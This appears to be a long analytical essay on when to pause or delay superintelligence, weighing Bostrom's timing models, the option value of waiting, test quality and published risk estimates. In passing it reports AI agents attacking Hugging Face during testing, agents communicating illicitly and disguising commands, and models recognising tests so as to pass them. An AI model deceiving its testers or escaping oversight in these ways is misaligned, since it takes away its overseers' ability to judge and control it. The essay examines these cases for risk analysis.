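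The analogy assumes the danger is already severe. A person on fire will certainly be badly hurt, so almost any risk of being cold later is worth taking. At a 5% risk of catastrophe, the choice is less obvious. Her point about later generations is stronger, because people in 2060 would know more about the risks than anyone does now. If they decided not to restart, they might have good reasons.

Bostrom describes how a pause could go on forever without anyone deciding that it should. People tend to put off something frightening when it is about to happen, and they may do the same at every new launch date. Even people with perfectly consistent preferences could postpone indefinitely. If those in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, each successive group will gain by waiting a few more decades. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, so the danger is greatest if a single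 dominant power or an international body controls the timing.

Governments can also make a technology practically unavailable without banning it. Building nuclear power plants has remained legal in the United States, but nuclear capacity there has barely changed since 1990, partly because regulators kept tightening the rules. A licensing system for AI that demanded proof of safety could have the same effect. Such restrictions would become harder to enforce as computing got cheaper. If the price of computing halves every two to three years, a rule that made chips ten times as expensive would lose its effect in seven to ten years.

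How long a pause must last to count as permanent depends on the moral view. A 60-year pause would outlast most people alive today, so for them it would be almost permanent. On the impersonal view, 60 years is trivial, and only a halt that humanity never reversed would matter. wolajacy can therefore be right that a pause would deprive most living people of their chance at AI's benefits, and Grace can also be right that humanity would eventually build the technology.

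If the halt were permanent, people who take the impersonal view would have to treat it much like extinction. Bostrom argued in 2003 for maximising the chance that humanity eventually reaches its potential, and a civilisation that never develops the necessary technology would not reach it. If reaching it requires advanced AI, a pause that lowers the risk of extinction by five percentage points is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of permanent stagnation by less than about five points.

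On the person-affecting view, the acceptable chance that a pause becomes permanent depends on how much the pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe. In Bostrom's basic model, a 2.6-year wait that cuts the risk from 20% to 3.4% is worthwhile if the chance that it never ends is at most 12%. If the risk starts at 50% and safety progresses at the same rate, that limit rises to about 45%. But if the risk starts at 20% and falls by only 10% a year, an eight-month wait reduces it so little that a one-in-a-thousand chance of permanence makes launching now the better choice.

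The design of the pause affects that chance. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, favours a pause in which one company stops its capability research and moves the staff to safety and product work, then resumes training if its rivals do not follow. Such a pause ends by design as long as anyone else keeps building. If every rival joined, it would resemble a global agreement, with no competitor to force a decision, and would need some other way to end.

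Some supporters of a global pause want it to last a long time. The blogger Scott Alexander supports working for one, but thinks companies and researchers should also prepare for failing to get it. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) describes a pause that would ideally last for decades, while people either developed technologies to prepare for AI, such as better safety methods or ways to increase human intelligence, or took steps to "fortify" the pause so that it could last indefinitely. Preparatory research would bring the restart closer, but fortifying the pause would make restarting harder, so anyone who supports a pause in order to enjoy AI's benefits later has reason to ask which its organisers intend.

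## When waiting lowers the risk

People can use a delay either to fix what is wrong with an AI system or to find out whether anything is wrong. Bostrom's basic timing formula represents both with a single yearly rate of safety progress. But finding out can justify a delay even if nobody improves the system.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists worked this out in the 1970s by studying decisions about land use. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that might destroy public forest. Planners can still build the road later if they wait, but they cannot get the old forest back once they cut it down. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed the same kind of choice, in which nobody yet knows how much the environmental damage will matter.

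A planner who waits before building the road can choose again with better information. If biologists find valuable plants in the forest, the road can go elsewhere, and if they find nothing, the planner can still build it. Comparing the average of the forest's possible values with the value of the road leaves out this advantage. Henry proved that deciding by averages leads to too many irreversible choices, even among people who don't mind risk. The gain from learning before committing is called the option value, or often quasi-option value, to separate it from an older idea about risk-averse consumers. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, a delay gains nothing if the extra time cannot resolve the uncertainty.

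Suppose that building superintelligence now has a 90% chance of an outcome worth +100 and a 10% chance of an outcome worth −500. On average, building now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40. Suppose also that a delay shrinks every outcome, good or bad, by a tenth. If people learn nothing while they wait, they will build anyway, and waiting is worth 36. If they find out for certain whether the system is dangerous, they will build only if it is safe, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81, about twice as much as building now.

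Real tests will fall somewhere in between. Let c be the chance that tests catch a dangerous system, and suppose that they never flag a safe one as dangerous. Waiting is then worth 36 + 45c, which is more than 40 when c is above about 9%.

The 45 points that perfect tests would add are the option value in this example. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that this value is never negative, but that waiting is still a mistake if the loss from delay exceeds the gain from learning. Here the delay loses only four points. If it took a quarter off the value of every outcome, tests would have to catch about 27% of dangerous systems for waiting to be better, and if it took off half, 80%. The example also treats a later catastrophe as a tenth less bad than an early one. If it would be just as bad, tests would have to catch 18% of dangerous systems instead of 9%.

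False alarms further weaken the case for waiting. Suppose that tests catch half of all dangerous systems but also flag some safe ones, and that nobody ever builds a flagged system. Waiting is then worse than building now if the tests flag more than about 23% of safe systems. The tests also need to be better if companies might ignore them. If there is only a one-in-five chance that a company would hold back a flagged system, the tests need to catch 44% of dangerous systems, rather than 9%, for waiting to be worthwhile.

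Waiting can involve irreversible commitments too. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied this problem in climate policy. Lower emissions today may prevent damage that nobody could undo, but money spent on pollution controls is wasted if the danger turns out to be small. With AI, a company that has used up its lead may not regain it, and a pause may prove impossible to end. In the example above, perfect tests would make waiting better even if it carried a 50% chance of never being able to build. If the tests caught only a fifth of dangerous systems, that chance would have to be below about 11% for waiting to be better.

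### Learning without building

Arrow and Fisher assumed that people would learn more whether or not anyone built the road. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning and contrast it with dependent learning, in which only building provides the information. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the California coast, whereas biologists can study a forest's plants without clearing it. Dependent learning strengthens the case for some building, but how much depends on the amount of building needed to learn. A few exploratory wells may be enough to show whether a whole oilfield is worthwhile.

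Amodei doubts that anyone could have used extra time well in 2023, because the research depended on more capable models. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world, and they were not capable of significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He writes that slowing down to work on their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 models could do all of these things, so researchers could observe the failures and test remedies. He also wants the extra time for public debate, because he thinks society must have a say in how people use AI.

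Comparing models to bacteria explains why alignment research in 2023 would have taught less than it would now, but a pause has other uses. Governments could have spent those years writing rules and training inspectors, which doesn't require a model that can deceive anyone. The comparison also gives no guidance on when to stop building, since a developer in 2029 could make the same comparison about the models of 2026. Amodei implies that the right time to stop is when models start to show the dangerous behaviour. That standard is sensible if the behaviour appears well before it can do irreversible harm.

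Companies may not use the extra time well. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls and needed to use the time to put them in place.

### Pausing once the system exists

Bostrom has modeled the idea of learning by building. In his model, until developers have a superintelligent system they could launch, researchers can study only weaker models and theory, and safety improves at a moderate rate. Afterwards they can examine the real system in confinement and use its abilities to speed up their work. He assumes that safety then improves very rapidly for weeks or months, fast for about a year, at roughly the original rate for several years, and very slowly after that. Because most of the gains come early,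 the best pause in many of his scenarios starts when the system is ready and lasts from a few months to a few years.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% when the system is ready. Suppose also that researchers halve it in the first three months, halve it again over the following year, and then reduce it by only 10% a year. On the person-affecting view, the best time to launch is after those 15 months, when the risk is 5%. The answer is the same whether the yearly death rate is Bostrom's 2.5% or the more realistic 0.75%.

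Now suppose that developers also spend an extra 15 months on safety before the system exists, when the risk falls by 10% a year. The final risk would drop from 5% to about 4.4%. On the person-affecting view, with an annual death rate of 0.75%, the risk would have to fall by about 0.9 percentage points to make up for the people who died during the delay. The delay would therefore not be worthwhile on that view, though it easily would be on the impersonal view. Bostrom finds that in many scenarios it is even best to shorten the years before the system exists, because fewer people die before the launch and rapid safety progress begins sooner.

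The model assumes that all the danger comes at launch and that developers could safely keep and study a superintelligent system for as long as they liked. Critics of speed have reason to reject both assumptions. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. If 15 months of study carried a 5% risk of catastrophe, the total risk in the example would be nearly 10% rather than 5%, and studying the system before launch would no longer be a low-risk way to learn about it.

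The burst of rapid progress is also a guess. Researchers would probably learn more from the real system than from its weaker predecessors, but nobody has measured how much more, and a system able to deceive its developers might be harder to study than a weak one. Lifland expects safety to take many years, even allowing for companies' plans to have AI speed up the research.

A late pause also requires a developer with enough of a lead to stop. CA23, a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, thinks Anthropic intends to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead for alignment research (*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, 2026). CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. In the example, a one-month pause would leave the risk at about 16%, so most of the benefit of a late pause would be lost. Bostrom estimates that the present leader is at most a few months ahead.

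Bostrom warns that if an early pause seems to achieve nothing, people may refuse to pause again when it would do more good. Badly designed rules might also take up effort needed for safety work, and society would have less experience with weaker systems before stronger ones arrived. But companies and governments have never carried out such a pause, and a first attempt might go badly if it came at the most dangerous moment. Lifland values Anthropic's 14-day waiting period partly because it provides practice.

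### Launching on the evidence

Bostrom's models with a fixed launch date assume that decision-makers know how risky the system is. In another model, they have to estimate the risk by testing. At the start, the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. Safety work then proceeds in the same phases as before, and researchers run a test each time it has cut the risk by another fifth. A system's chance of failing a test equals its risk, so one with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails 20% of the time.

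Even a crude test like this is very informative at first. Ignoring improvements made between tests, one pass lowers the average estimate of the risk from 50% to about 20%, while one failure raises it to about 80%. A second pass lowers the estimate to about 12% and a third to about 9%. Each pass is less informative than the last because repeated tests soon rule out the worst systems but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

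In this model, the best plan is to launch fairly soon if the system keeps passing its tests and to keep working on it if it keeps failing. This typically leads to a launch within a year or two when the initial risk is low, and to a longer wait when it is high. Testing always improves the expected outcome, sometimes by allowing an earlier launch and sometimes by lowering the risk at launch. The improvements are small in percentage terms, which Bostrom attributes partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and insensitive.

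He also assumed that dangerous systems fail tests more often than safe ones. This would not hold for a badly motivated system that could recognise tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised them. If a dangerous system could pass one test by recognising it, it could probably pass the next ten the same way, so many passes would be little better evidence of safety than one. In the example that began with 90% and 10%, c would be close to zero and waiting would be worth about 36, less than building at once.

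This suggests that the most valuable use of a delay may be to improve the tests. Amodei says whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well developers can look inside it and see what it is doing. Such methods could expose a system that behaves well only under observation. They would raise c directly, and researchers can develop many of them on existing models.

### How much time the present measures would buy

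In December 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated how long several forms of restraint would delay two milestones. The first is AI that matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates AI research. The second is AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. The table gives the group's median estimates.

| Waiting period before a new model may help to build its successors | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
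|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures for 60 to 90 days assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. The possible delays to both milestones range widely around these medians. Anthropic's six-week training delay pushes the milestones back by only two or three days because the company's other research continues.

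Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, harshly criticizes the 14-day wait. He compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when the only safe thing is to stop. He assumes, optimistically, that once AI is improving itself, it will take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks. The AI Futures Project's estimates of the total delay are lower still, presumably because researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait.

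Even so, only about 0.13% of the people alive today would die during a two-month delay to superintelligence. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 10%, the delay is worthwhile on the person-affecting view as long as it lowers the risk by about 0.11 percentage points. Safety work that halved the risk every year would lower it by 1.1 points in two months, and even work that reduced it by 10% a year would lower it by about 0.17 points. Häggström is therefore right that the reduction would be small, since the risk would still be about 9% at best, but this is no reason to reject the measures.

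The many years Lifland expects could be needed even if safety research went well. If the risk is 50% today and halves every year, it takes nearly six years to fall to 1%. If it falls by a tenth of its current level each year, it takes about 37 years.

Lifland and Amodei also disagree about how to restrain AI development. Amodei would block models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety has improved to match, whereas the AI Futures Project sees more promise in capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. Like Bostrom's testing model, Amodei's approach depends on good tests. Lifland supports letting governments block dangerous models, but expects disputes over which models are dangerous because the science of risk assessment is still weak. A cap on computing power would slow progress even if nobody could tell whether a particular model was safe, but it would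 slow safe models as well as dangerous ones.

### What five years might achieve

Few people have quantified how much a long slowdown would improve safety. In one online debate, where neither side had measurements to cite, an advocate guessed that a well-timed five-year slowdown for the sake of safety would cut existential risk by about half, and possibly more, because it would massively increase the total amount of safety work. An opponent doubted that even a long, well-timed delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount.

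Halving the risk in five years means reducing it by about 13% a year. About 3.75% of the people alive today would die during those five years, so on the person-affecting view a slowdown that halved the risk would be worthwhile only if the risk started above about 7%. If the opponent is right, a five-year slowdown would be a mistake on this view at almost any starting risk, but on the impersonal view a reduction far smaller than one percentage point would still justify it.

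Governments could agree to a one-year slowdown without settling this disagreement, and extend it only if the work was going well. But present methods cannot measure the risk precisely enough to show whether a year's work has reached the break-even point. Governments would have to rely on rougher signs, such as whether researchers could reliably find faults that colleagues had planted in a model, or whether the same failures recurred in each new generation of models.

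## Whether the argument is Pascalian

Since nobody can measure the risk precisely, critics suspect that the case for waiting depends mostly on the size of the loss. They object that an enormous loss multiplied by a small, arbitrary probability is still a large number, which can justify almost anything. They call such reasoning Pascalian, after the mathematician Blaise Pascal.

### The wager and the mugging

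In Pascal's wager, believers gain eternal happiness if God exists and lose only some ordinary pleasures if he doesn't. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so belief looks like the better bet however unlikely God may be. But the same reasoning supports rival religions. Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could say just the same, a point cited in The New Republic's review of Robert Wright's book on AI, *The God Test*.

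Pascal's mugging is a variant of Pascal's wager with finite stakes. In a 2007 blog post, Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill more people than ordinary notation can express. In Bostrom's version, a dialogue in the journal *Analysis* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back with a reward. When Pascal doubts him, the mugger raises the offer.

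The mugger exploits expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If Pascal thinks there is one chance in a trillion that the mugger will pay, a promise worth more than a trillion wallets gives handing over his wallet a higher expected value than keeping it. Pascal could reply that bigger promises are harder to believe, but this works only if the probability he assigns to them falls at least as fast as the promise grows. *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?* presents the case as a finite version of the wager and a problem for anyone who maximises expected value without any limit on how good an outcome can be. Yudkowsky thought the case showed that something was wrong with the arithmetic, and he did not recommend paying.

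An argument is Pascalian in the objectionable sense if the probability it relies on is tiny, no evidence supports that probability, and the stake is so vast that nothing else matters. The argument for buying fire insurance has none of these features, because insurers know how often houses burn and the most an owner can lose is a house and its contents.

The writer Cory Doctorow called the case for AI safety Pascalian in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), after sharing a stage with Yoshua Bengio in Montreal. Bengio had insisted that the mere possibility of superhuman AI doing terrible things made it wildly irresponsible not to take precautions. Doctorow does not think present methods will lead to intelligence at all, so he thought Bengio's argument rested only on the size of the threat. The charge therefore depends on his view of the probability, and someone who put it at 10% would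 not consider Bengio's remark Pascalian.

The technology site Techdirt jokingly labelled Moody's September 2026 article *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* "from the Pascal's-AI-wager dept". The label is an odd fit because Moody describes in detail what AI agents had done that year.

*Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, an earlier essay by the philosopher Derek Leben, opens with a 2008 lawsuit against the physics laboratory CERN. Opponents of its new particle collider feared that it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists could reply that cosmic rays had caused more violent collisions on Earth for billions of years without harm, but AI developers have no comparable record.

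### How likely people think it is

Most recent estimates of the risk are not tiny. Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks there is about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI, though he does not claim precision. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), he explains that several basic debates about AI remain open, and he expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course.

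Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that the figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. She also restated his decade as "by 2030", which makes his claim much stronger. Paul Christiano gave no number but spoke of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

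The Forecasting Research Institute collects estimates more systematically, by surveying a standing panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records on ordinary predictions. In May and June 2026 it asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 5%. In September the institute put similar questions to four leading AI models, and their median answer was 12.3% (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026).

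*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports higher figures from 59 people already worried about AI, who attended a summit on existential risk and answered in February 2026. Critics pointed out that the organisers had mostly invited people from one school of thought.

| Who and when | Method | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving, October 2026 | Personal judgement | Everyone dies because of AI | About 50% |
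| Hubinger, September 2026 | Personal judgement | AI kills everyone within a decade | Over 10% |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | Survey of 59 people | Extinction or permanent loss of human power by 2100 | Median 25%, range 5% to 95% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | Median forecast | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 5% |
| AI models, September 2026 | Median of four models | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 12.3% |

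None of these is exactly the p in the break-even rule. Humanity could probably recover from losing a tenth of its people, so the forecasts in the last two rows include disasters that do not belong in p. Those forecasts also leave out a permanent loss of control that kills few people.

The 5% median estimate of extinction risk that campaigners often quote is out of date. It comes from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023, before most of the systems that worry people today existed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a newer survey, in which more than half of the researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development. But people can hold that policy preference for reasons other than the risk of extinction.

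Superforecasters have been the most sceptical. In a 2022 tournament that Rose Hadshar wrote up with the institute, they put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while experts put it at 3%. The institute then brought together 22 people with opposing views to work on the question. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group still gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics 0.12%.

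Even 0.12%, about one chance in 830, is not a Pascalian probability. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* notes that people routinely insure or take precautions against one-in-a-million risks. In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, the writer Ozy Brennan guesses perhaps 1%, far below what people who work on AI safety told Brennan. But red hair is roughly that common, and people reason about such chances all the time. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a billion could still call the argument Pascalian, but few people who have made a forecast believe that.

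### Whether the estimates are good enough for policy

An estimate of the chance of AI extinction can be high and still be unfounded. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a government restricting people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine. Insurers can justify a probability by counting past accidents, and astronomers by calculating orbits. But there are no past AI extinctions to count and no tested theory for calculating the chance of one, so estimates rest on personal judgement, or "feelings dressed up as numbers".

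A good record on ordinary questions does not show that a forecaster's estimates of rare events are reliable, because rare events give forecasters almost no feedback. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 50 independent disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a one-in-a-million chance. If none of them happens, that result is unsurprising even on the first forecaster's estimates, which gave it a 61% chance.

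The forecasts support the objection. Among participants in the 2022 tournament, the middle 90% of estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction ran from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered zero. The organisers also found that the public's median estimate of existential risk fell from 5% to one in 15 million when they phrased the question differently. Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that Geoffrey Hinton has called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

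Benthall treats risk as hazard multiplied by exposure and by vulnerability, which is how easily the hazard could harm what is exposed to it. The exposure is enormous, since it includes every human life until the Sun burns out, but he complains that nobody has said precisely what the hazard is. If the danger is an engineered virus, for example, the probability of catastrophe depends on facts about viruses that AI researchers have not established. His complaint is fair for many brief statements of the danger, but less fair for scenarios that describe a takeover step by step.

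*Red teaming existential risk from AI* recommends dismissing long-range forecasts that deserve little confidence. But a government that dismisses them still has to choose a policy. If it lets companies continue developing AI, it is acting as if the risk were acceptably low, and it has no better evidence for that. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict others. Brennan puts it on the developers, because engineers who make batteries or malaria vaccines would find it absurd to be asked whether their product might kill everyone, whereas many AI researchers say that theirs might. Better forecasts would not resolve this disagreement about who has the burden of proof.

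PauseAI makes a similar point by asking whether anyone would board a new aeroplane whose engineers gave it a 14% chance of crashing. The 14% is the mean from the 2023 survey, but few people would board at the median of 5% either, so the choice of average hardly matters. However, aeroplane engineers would base their figure on test results, which the survey respondents did not have, and a passenger who refuses to board does not give up a possible cure, as a patient might if AI were paused.

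How much the unreliability of risk forecasts matters depends on the length of the pause. On the person-affecting view, a two-month delay breaks even if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by just over a tenth of a percentage point, whether that risk starts at 1% or at 10%. A government can therefore defend a short delay without knowing which starting figure is right, provided it expects some progress on safety. But about 7.5% of the people alive today would die during a ten-year delay, so a delay that long cannot be worthwhile on this view unless the risk starts above 7.5%. We cannot tell from present forecasts whether it does, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the decision about a long delay cannot be based on them.

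The evidence has since improved. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators of the Hugging Face attack, had expected to find that a few agents had escaped. Moody reports that she found about 1,200 agents communicating illicitly, and that in about 7% of the transcripts an agent pretended to run one command while running another. Cotra judged the incident to be more than halfway from the cheating researchers had seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This is a personal judgement, but the behaviour behind it is on record, so others can examine it and disagree.

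Better forecasting could help too. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark of ordinary questions. Nobody knows how well that skill carries over to unusual questions, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the abilities still to test. A decision about a pause requires conditional forecasts, because knowing that the risk is 10% is of little use to a government unless it also knows what the risk would be if it waited.

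The closest available estimate of how much a pause would reduce the risk comes from the expert panel in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, and at 2% if progress is slow and AI remains only a capable assistant. On the person-affecting view, a drop from 10% to 2% would justify waiting about 11 years if every such catastrophe were irrecoverable and a pause produced the whole drop. Both assumptions favor a pause. A world where AI progresses slowly because the technology is hard may differ in many ways from one where governments stop it by treaty.

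### What the size of the stake adds

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), the mathematician and Fields medallist Timothy Gowers explains why he agreed to advise the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This calculation counts only people who are alive now.

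About 8.3 billion people are alive, and a thousandth of that is 8.3 million. Gowers's calculation treats a 0.1% reduction in risk as a tenth of a percentage point. If the 0.1% meant a thousandth of a 10% risk, the answer would be 830,000, still a great many people. Gowers does not show that mathematicians could achieve either reduction, and he says he is very uncertain how worried to be. His calculation shows only that a small reduction would be worth a lot of effort, even to someone who gives no weight to future generations.

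Bostrom made a far more extreme version of the argument in his 2013 paper on existential risk. He claimed that lowering the risk by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. He multiplied 10¹⁶ possible future lives by 10⁻⁸, which gives 100 million. If only people alive today count, the same reduction saves about 83 expected lives, so practically all the value comes from people who may never exist.

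In a 2016 book, Häggström wrote that he felt "extremely uneasy" at the thought of politicians taking this claim literally. He imagined the head of the CIA telling the president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying humanity. One millionth of 10¹⁶ lives is ten billion, over a hundred times the population of Germany, so a president who trusted the arithmetic might bomb the whole country.

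One of Brennan's readers questions this arithmetic, suggesting that the tiny probability in such arguments is the chance that the enormous future ever happens, and that a high risk of extinction makes that chance smaller. If humanity faced a steady 10% risk of extinction every century, it would last only about ten centuries on average. With a billion people alive at a time, as in Bostrom's estimate, cutting this century's risk by one millionth of a percentage point would then save about 100 future lives instead of 100 million. The larger figure depends on the further assumption that the danger falls almost to zero after the present period, which could happen if, for instance, people spread to other planets or built a reliable protective AI.

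The simple break-even rule for waiting does not depend on an enormous future, because the size of the benefit cancels out. Bostrom's 2003 reasoning does, so it can justify a 20-year pause that reduces risk by an amount too small to measure. The Pascalian objection applies to that defense of a pause, but not to one based on an expected fall in risk of several percentage points.

### Fanaticism

Some philosophers accept the arithmetic even in extreme cases. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) defends the view that a tiny chance of a vast enough gain or loss outweighs any certain ordinary one. Wilkinson does not find this view, called fanaticism, attractive, but he argues that rejecting it leads to something worse.

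*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, uses a story to show why Pascalian reasoning is so hard to reject. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. That seems an excellent trade, and so does the next one, for 100 years at 99.9% of the previous chance. After 50,000 such trades, the ticket promises an unimaginably long life but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

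Beckstead and Thomas consider a series of trades that starts from a sure good, each offering a vastly better prize at slightly lower odds. They show that every response has a drawback. Someone who accepts every trade is reckless, and will give up the sure good for a practically hopeless gamble. Someone who stops at some point is timid, because they refuse a vastly better prize to avoid an almost unnoticeable drop in the odds. The remaining option is to deny that if one gamble is better than a second, and the second better than a third, the first must be better than the third.

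Wilkinson also raises a stranger problem for many theories that reject fanaticism. On these theories, which of two gambles is better can depend on how much good there was in some distant place that neither gamble affects, such as the ancient Indus Valley. Someone might then prefer one gamble today while knowing that they would switch to the other whatever archaeologists discovered there.

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton argues that people may ignore probabilities below some threshold, and puts his own at about one in two quadrillion. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon had chosen one in 10,000, reasoning that this was roughly a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying that day, which nobody worries about. The difficulty is that any danger, even a 10% risk of catastrophe, can be divided into more specific possibilities, and with enough detail the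 probability of each falls below any threshold. Monton's rule therefore needs a principled way to decide how finely to divide the possibilities.

Another way to avoid the mugging is to cap how good or bad an outcome can be. Speyer mentions this option in *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* but says it has problems. The mugger's argument then fails, because past some point a larger promise adds almost nothing. But a cap also implies that saving another billion people would hardly matter if the outcome were already near the limit.

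The dispute over fanaticism remains open, but it has little bearing on the usual case for a pause. A reduction of one percentage point in the risk of catastrophe is 100 times Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000. The dispute matters only for arguments that rely on far smaller reductions. On Bostrom's 2003 reasoning, for example, a reduction of about one in 50 million would justify a 20-year pause. Buffon would ignore a probability that small, but Monton would not.

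### The chance that one act prevents it

The argument may be Pascalian even if the risk of catastrophe is high, because what matters is the chance that acting changes the result. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026), Elliott Thornley imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or to hell. A stranger offers to fix the toss in return for your wallet. Paying him would be foolish even though the chance of hell is 50%, because he is almost certainly lying.

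Monton's proposal to ignore unlikely outcomes would not stop Thornley's mugger, since hell is likely whatever anyone does. The probability threshold would have to apply to the chance that an act changes the outcome.

The chance of preventing extinction is large for the governments that could agree on a pause, if a pause works at all, but much smaller for a single campaigner. Suppose a treaty would lower the risk of extinction by five percentage points, and a million campaigners together raise the chance of a treaty by ten points. Each campaigner then has about a one-in-200-million chance of preventing extinction, which is worth roughly 40 expected lives before subtracting anything for people who die during the delay. That chance is a few times smaller than the chance that one American's vote decides a presidential election, and most people do not consider voting a case of Pascal's mugging.

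Thornley thinks an individual's chance of making a difference is high enough that the argument isn't Pascalian, because the situation is unsettled and most people are only a few acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. But people campaigning on the other side have similar connections, so closeness alone is weak evidence of influence.

A campaigner could also make things worse, for example by winning a badly designed pause that lets a more careless developer take the lead. When the chances of helping and of harming are both minute, it can be hard to tell which is larger, and multiplying both by eight billion lives does not make it easier. This is a practical form of Diderot's objection. Campaigners can answer it only by giving reasons to think their particular proposal would reduce the risk.

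### Gambling on a vast benefit

The developers' argument can also have the structure of Pascal's wager when the only alternative to building superintelligence now is never building it, because the acceptable risk then approaches 100% as the promised benefit grows. If superintelligence would make the future more than a million times as good as it would otherwise be, even a one-in-a-million chance of success would justify the attempt.

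Bostrom's own example is less extreme. His 97% limit means accepting a 3% chance of success, which is small but not tiny, and the prize of 1,400 years of life is finite. The result still depends on the size of the prize, and nobody has evidence that a superintelligence could deliver it. Häggström's unease about politicians who take vast numbers literally also applies to this calculation. Capping the prize's value would lower the acceptable risk, as capping the value of extra income does in Jones's models.

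The Pascalian structure disappears when the choice is between building advanced AI now and building it later, as it did for the advocates of a pause. A vast benefit is therefore an argument against a permanent ban but not against waiting a few years.

Doctorow treats the people paying for AI as making a Pascalian wager and asks how they would ever know they had lost. By April 2026, he writes, they had spent more than $1.4 trillion without creating a godlike machine, and they could always say that the next trillion might do it. His question is a good challenge to investors who think no sum could be too large, but it is weaker against the claim that AI keeps improving, since the spending has produced measurable progress, including models that match the best human forecasters.

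Claims about AI's benefits need evidence as much as claims about its dangers do. Critics who dismiss a 10% chance of extinction as a made-up number should be equally wary of Amodei's timeline for curing most major diseases, since no forecaster has a track record of predicting what a superintelligence would do for medicine.

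## Dangers that AI could reduce

Developers can promise that AI will protect people against other disasters, and this benefit would change the argument more than another medical cure would, because the case for waiting assumes that a delay brings no comparable danger. A world without superintelligence still has nuclear weapons, laboratories able to create new germs, and whatever technologies people invent next. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence under human control could help governments avoid wars and defend against new biological weapons, so a pause would leave people exposed to these dangers for longer. An assessment of the risk from AI should therefore also count the dangers it might reduce.

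### Background risk and transition risk

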